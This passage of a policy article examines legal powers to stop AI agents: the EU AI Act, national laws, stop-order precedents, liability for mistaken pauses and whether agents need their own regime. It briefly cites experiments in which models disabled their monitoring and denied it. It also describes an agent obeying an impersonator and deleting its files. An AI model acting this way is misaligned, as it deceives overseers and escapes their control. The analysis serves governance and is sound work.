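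The stop button covers one system at a time because the Act mostly treats each system as a product with a maker and a user. The Act does address interaction in its robustness requirements, under which makers must build systems that withstand errors arising from contact with people or other systems. They may do this with backups or fail-safe plans. These requirements protect the individual system, but do much less to prevent harm to its surroundings from many such systems operating at once.

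The Act also has something close to a limit on learning. A substantial change to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment. If the system keeps learning after release, its maker can describe the expected changes in advance, and those changes need no new assessment. For instance, a maker of navigation software could specify how far the learning rate may move. But the maker proposes this range for its own product, so the Act doesn't address whether 250,000 cars could all use it safely.

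National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system. The company generally has up to 15 working days to comply, though an authority can set a shorter deadline. That timescale suits a badly designed product, but a surge among agents could be over within an hour.

### Do any laws require pauses between agents?

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws and company policies, from the US, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI. None fully specifies how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when operation may resume.

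Korea's law on digital services provides for an "emergency shutdown", but only when a government agency requests one. In the US, members of Congress introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Perez found no US law specific to AI that lets the authorities halt a system already in operation. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their models, but the governor vetoed it. Britain has no general AI law.

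Under rules in force since October 2024, automated share traders in China must report their programs to the exchanges, which can charge high-frequency traders more. These rules are a kind of limit on interaction. They apply to AI agents that trade shares, but not to those that shop, negotiate or book deliveries.

No law in this group appears to specifically require AI agents from different companies to pause together, return to earlier strategies or limit how often they interact. The survey was a search for powers to stop systems, so it is better evidence about pauses than about reversion or limits on interaction. The closest rules cover particular activities, such as trading shares or charging cars, and would apply equally to simple programs.

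### Who may order a stop, and on what evidence?

Perez argues that a kill switch needs legal rules establishing who may use it, what evidence justifies using it, and whose knowledge counts. These rules differ among older technologies. Anyone may press the stop button beside an escalator, because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. In a Californian oil refinery, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge may order one.

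Trains combine the two approaches. On modern carriages, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to a place where people can get off safely. Similarly, any company in a marketplace for AI agents could raise an alarm about a surge, and the operator would decide whether to stop at once or let deliveries already under way finish first.

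Agents or their platforms would also need a reliable way to check who sent an order to stop. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. If agents obeyed any message that looked official, an attacker could fake an emergency order from the regulator to shut down a competitor or a hospital's suppliers.

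Governments have ordered stops on very different kinds of evidence, as three of Perez's cases show.

| What stopped | Who ordered it | Evidence at the time | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX flights, March 2019 | US aviation authority | Two crashes, but no finding of cause | Flights could resume from November 2020, after required changes to each aircraft |
| Deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, 2010 | US Interior Department | The Deepwater Horizon blowout | A court blocked the order, and the department issued another |
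| Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | A demonstrated way around the models' safeguards | Full access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic blocked that method |

The aviation authority grounded the aircraft before it knew the cause, which is sometimes necessary, but let those already in the air complete their flights. It allowed flights to resume after specific repairs instead of on a set date. A regulator could likewise require a repair before AI agents restart, if it knew which strategies had caused the trouble.

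In the drilling case, the court objected to a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Owners of AI agents could make the same objection to a pause on a whole population, and with more justification, since each agent might be safe by itself. A regulator could defend such a pause more easily under a law that let it act on the state of the group, such as a measured surge in load, without showing that any one agent was defective.

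In the Anthropic case, the company disputed the evidence, arguing that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders had little basis for judging who was right. A secret trigger would create the same difficulty.

Agents can also distort the evidence. Perez cites experiments in which models disabled their monitoring and then denied it. The tests were contrived and do not show how common such behaviour is, but they are a reason to base a decision to stop the agents on records they cannot edit, such as the payments a bank has processed.

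Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported cases of harm from AI. Nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept. That is probably too high an estimate of how often harmful systems go unstopped, because a stop that prevents harm may never become a reported incident. For harms such as fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually could have intervened but lacked clear legal authority. For physical harms and AI agents, the technical ability to stop the system was more often missing. This suggests that a new legal power to stop agents would achieve little unless somebody also built the technical means to use it.

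Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain a way of stopping an agentic system at every point where somebody can halt it. He also proposes an emergency power over the infrastructure that agents run on, a right to the evidence for regulators and independent evaluators, and planning for stops that fail.

### Who pays for a mistaken stop?

The AI laws that Perez examined do not settle who is liable for a wrongful stop. In stock markets, traders usually bear the cost of one. US courts generally protect exchanges from damages when the exchanges act as regulators. In 2005, for example, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit over trades that Nasdaq had cancelled. British law protects financial regulators from most claims for damages unless they acted in bad faith.

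Protection from lawsuits affects how quickly an operator will act. Suppose that pausing a delivery marketplace for an hour costs the businesses on it $200,000, and that pausing during a real crisis saves them $5 million. A pause is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 4% chance of being real, because 4% of $5 million is $200,000. If the operator must pay for mistaken pauses but gains nothing from correct ones, it will want to be almost certain before it acts. If it pays nothing for any pause, it may pause too readily, particularly if people would blame it for a crisis.

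Only about one in 54 alarms (1.9%) from the monitor described earlier was real, so pausing after a single alarm would cost the businesses more than it saved. An operator with full legal protection might still pause.

One compromise would protect an operator from liability if it followed a published procedure, but not if it ignored the procedure or used a pause to harm a competitor. A small levy on members could fund compensation for businesses that suffered unusually large losses. But compensation would not undo the harm if a pause kept a hospital from receiving medicine.

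The economic harm from a pause can also outlast the pause. After the drilling moratorium, rigs left the Gulf, and Perez cites an estimate that the region lost about 60,000 jobs. The oil spill also did economic damage, so the moratorium's effect is hard to isolate. A company that depended on AI agents might similarly move them to another country after one long, badly explained pause.

### Do autonomous agents need their own regime?

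Supporters of technology-neutral law argue that regulators should care about what a program does, not how it works. An order for a million shares at an absurd price is dangerous whether a person, a simple program or a language model sent it, and the same check blocks all three. A special regime for AI agents would also have to define them, which would encourage firms to redesign their products to fall outside the definition. The FSB and the bodies that set financial standards favour a technology-neutral approach. GFMA, a trade association for large financial firms, also prefers broad principles to prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). Its members would have to pay for any new requirements, but the argument about definitions is still sound.

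The case for a separate regime is that existing rules depend on conditions that agents can break. RTS 6 depends on somebody deciding to update a program, and many safeguards depend on a person having time to intervene. Breeden said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She pointed to payments, where regulators and industry still have to work out how a customer authorises an agent to make many purchases and who is liable when one goes wrong. The British government plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt.

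The two sides agree more than their labels suggest, because the largest gap in existing rules concerns groups of agents rather than AI itself. A rule that limits the combined load of car chargers, or requires every trader to stop when a market falls by a set amount, needs no definition of AI. Regulators could write many of the missing rules this way. AI-specific rules are easier to justify where learning itself causes the difficulty, such as deciding how much an agent may change before its firm must retest it.

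Technology-neutral law also works only where a regulator already has the right powers. An AI agent that trades shares must go through a licensed firm or broker, which has to check its orders. For agents without such a gatekeeper, a government would first have to decide which businesses, such as payment companies or marketplaces, should act as one, and give some authority the power to instruct them.
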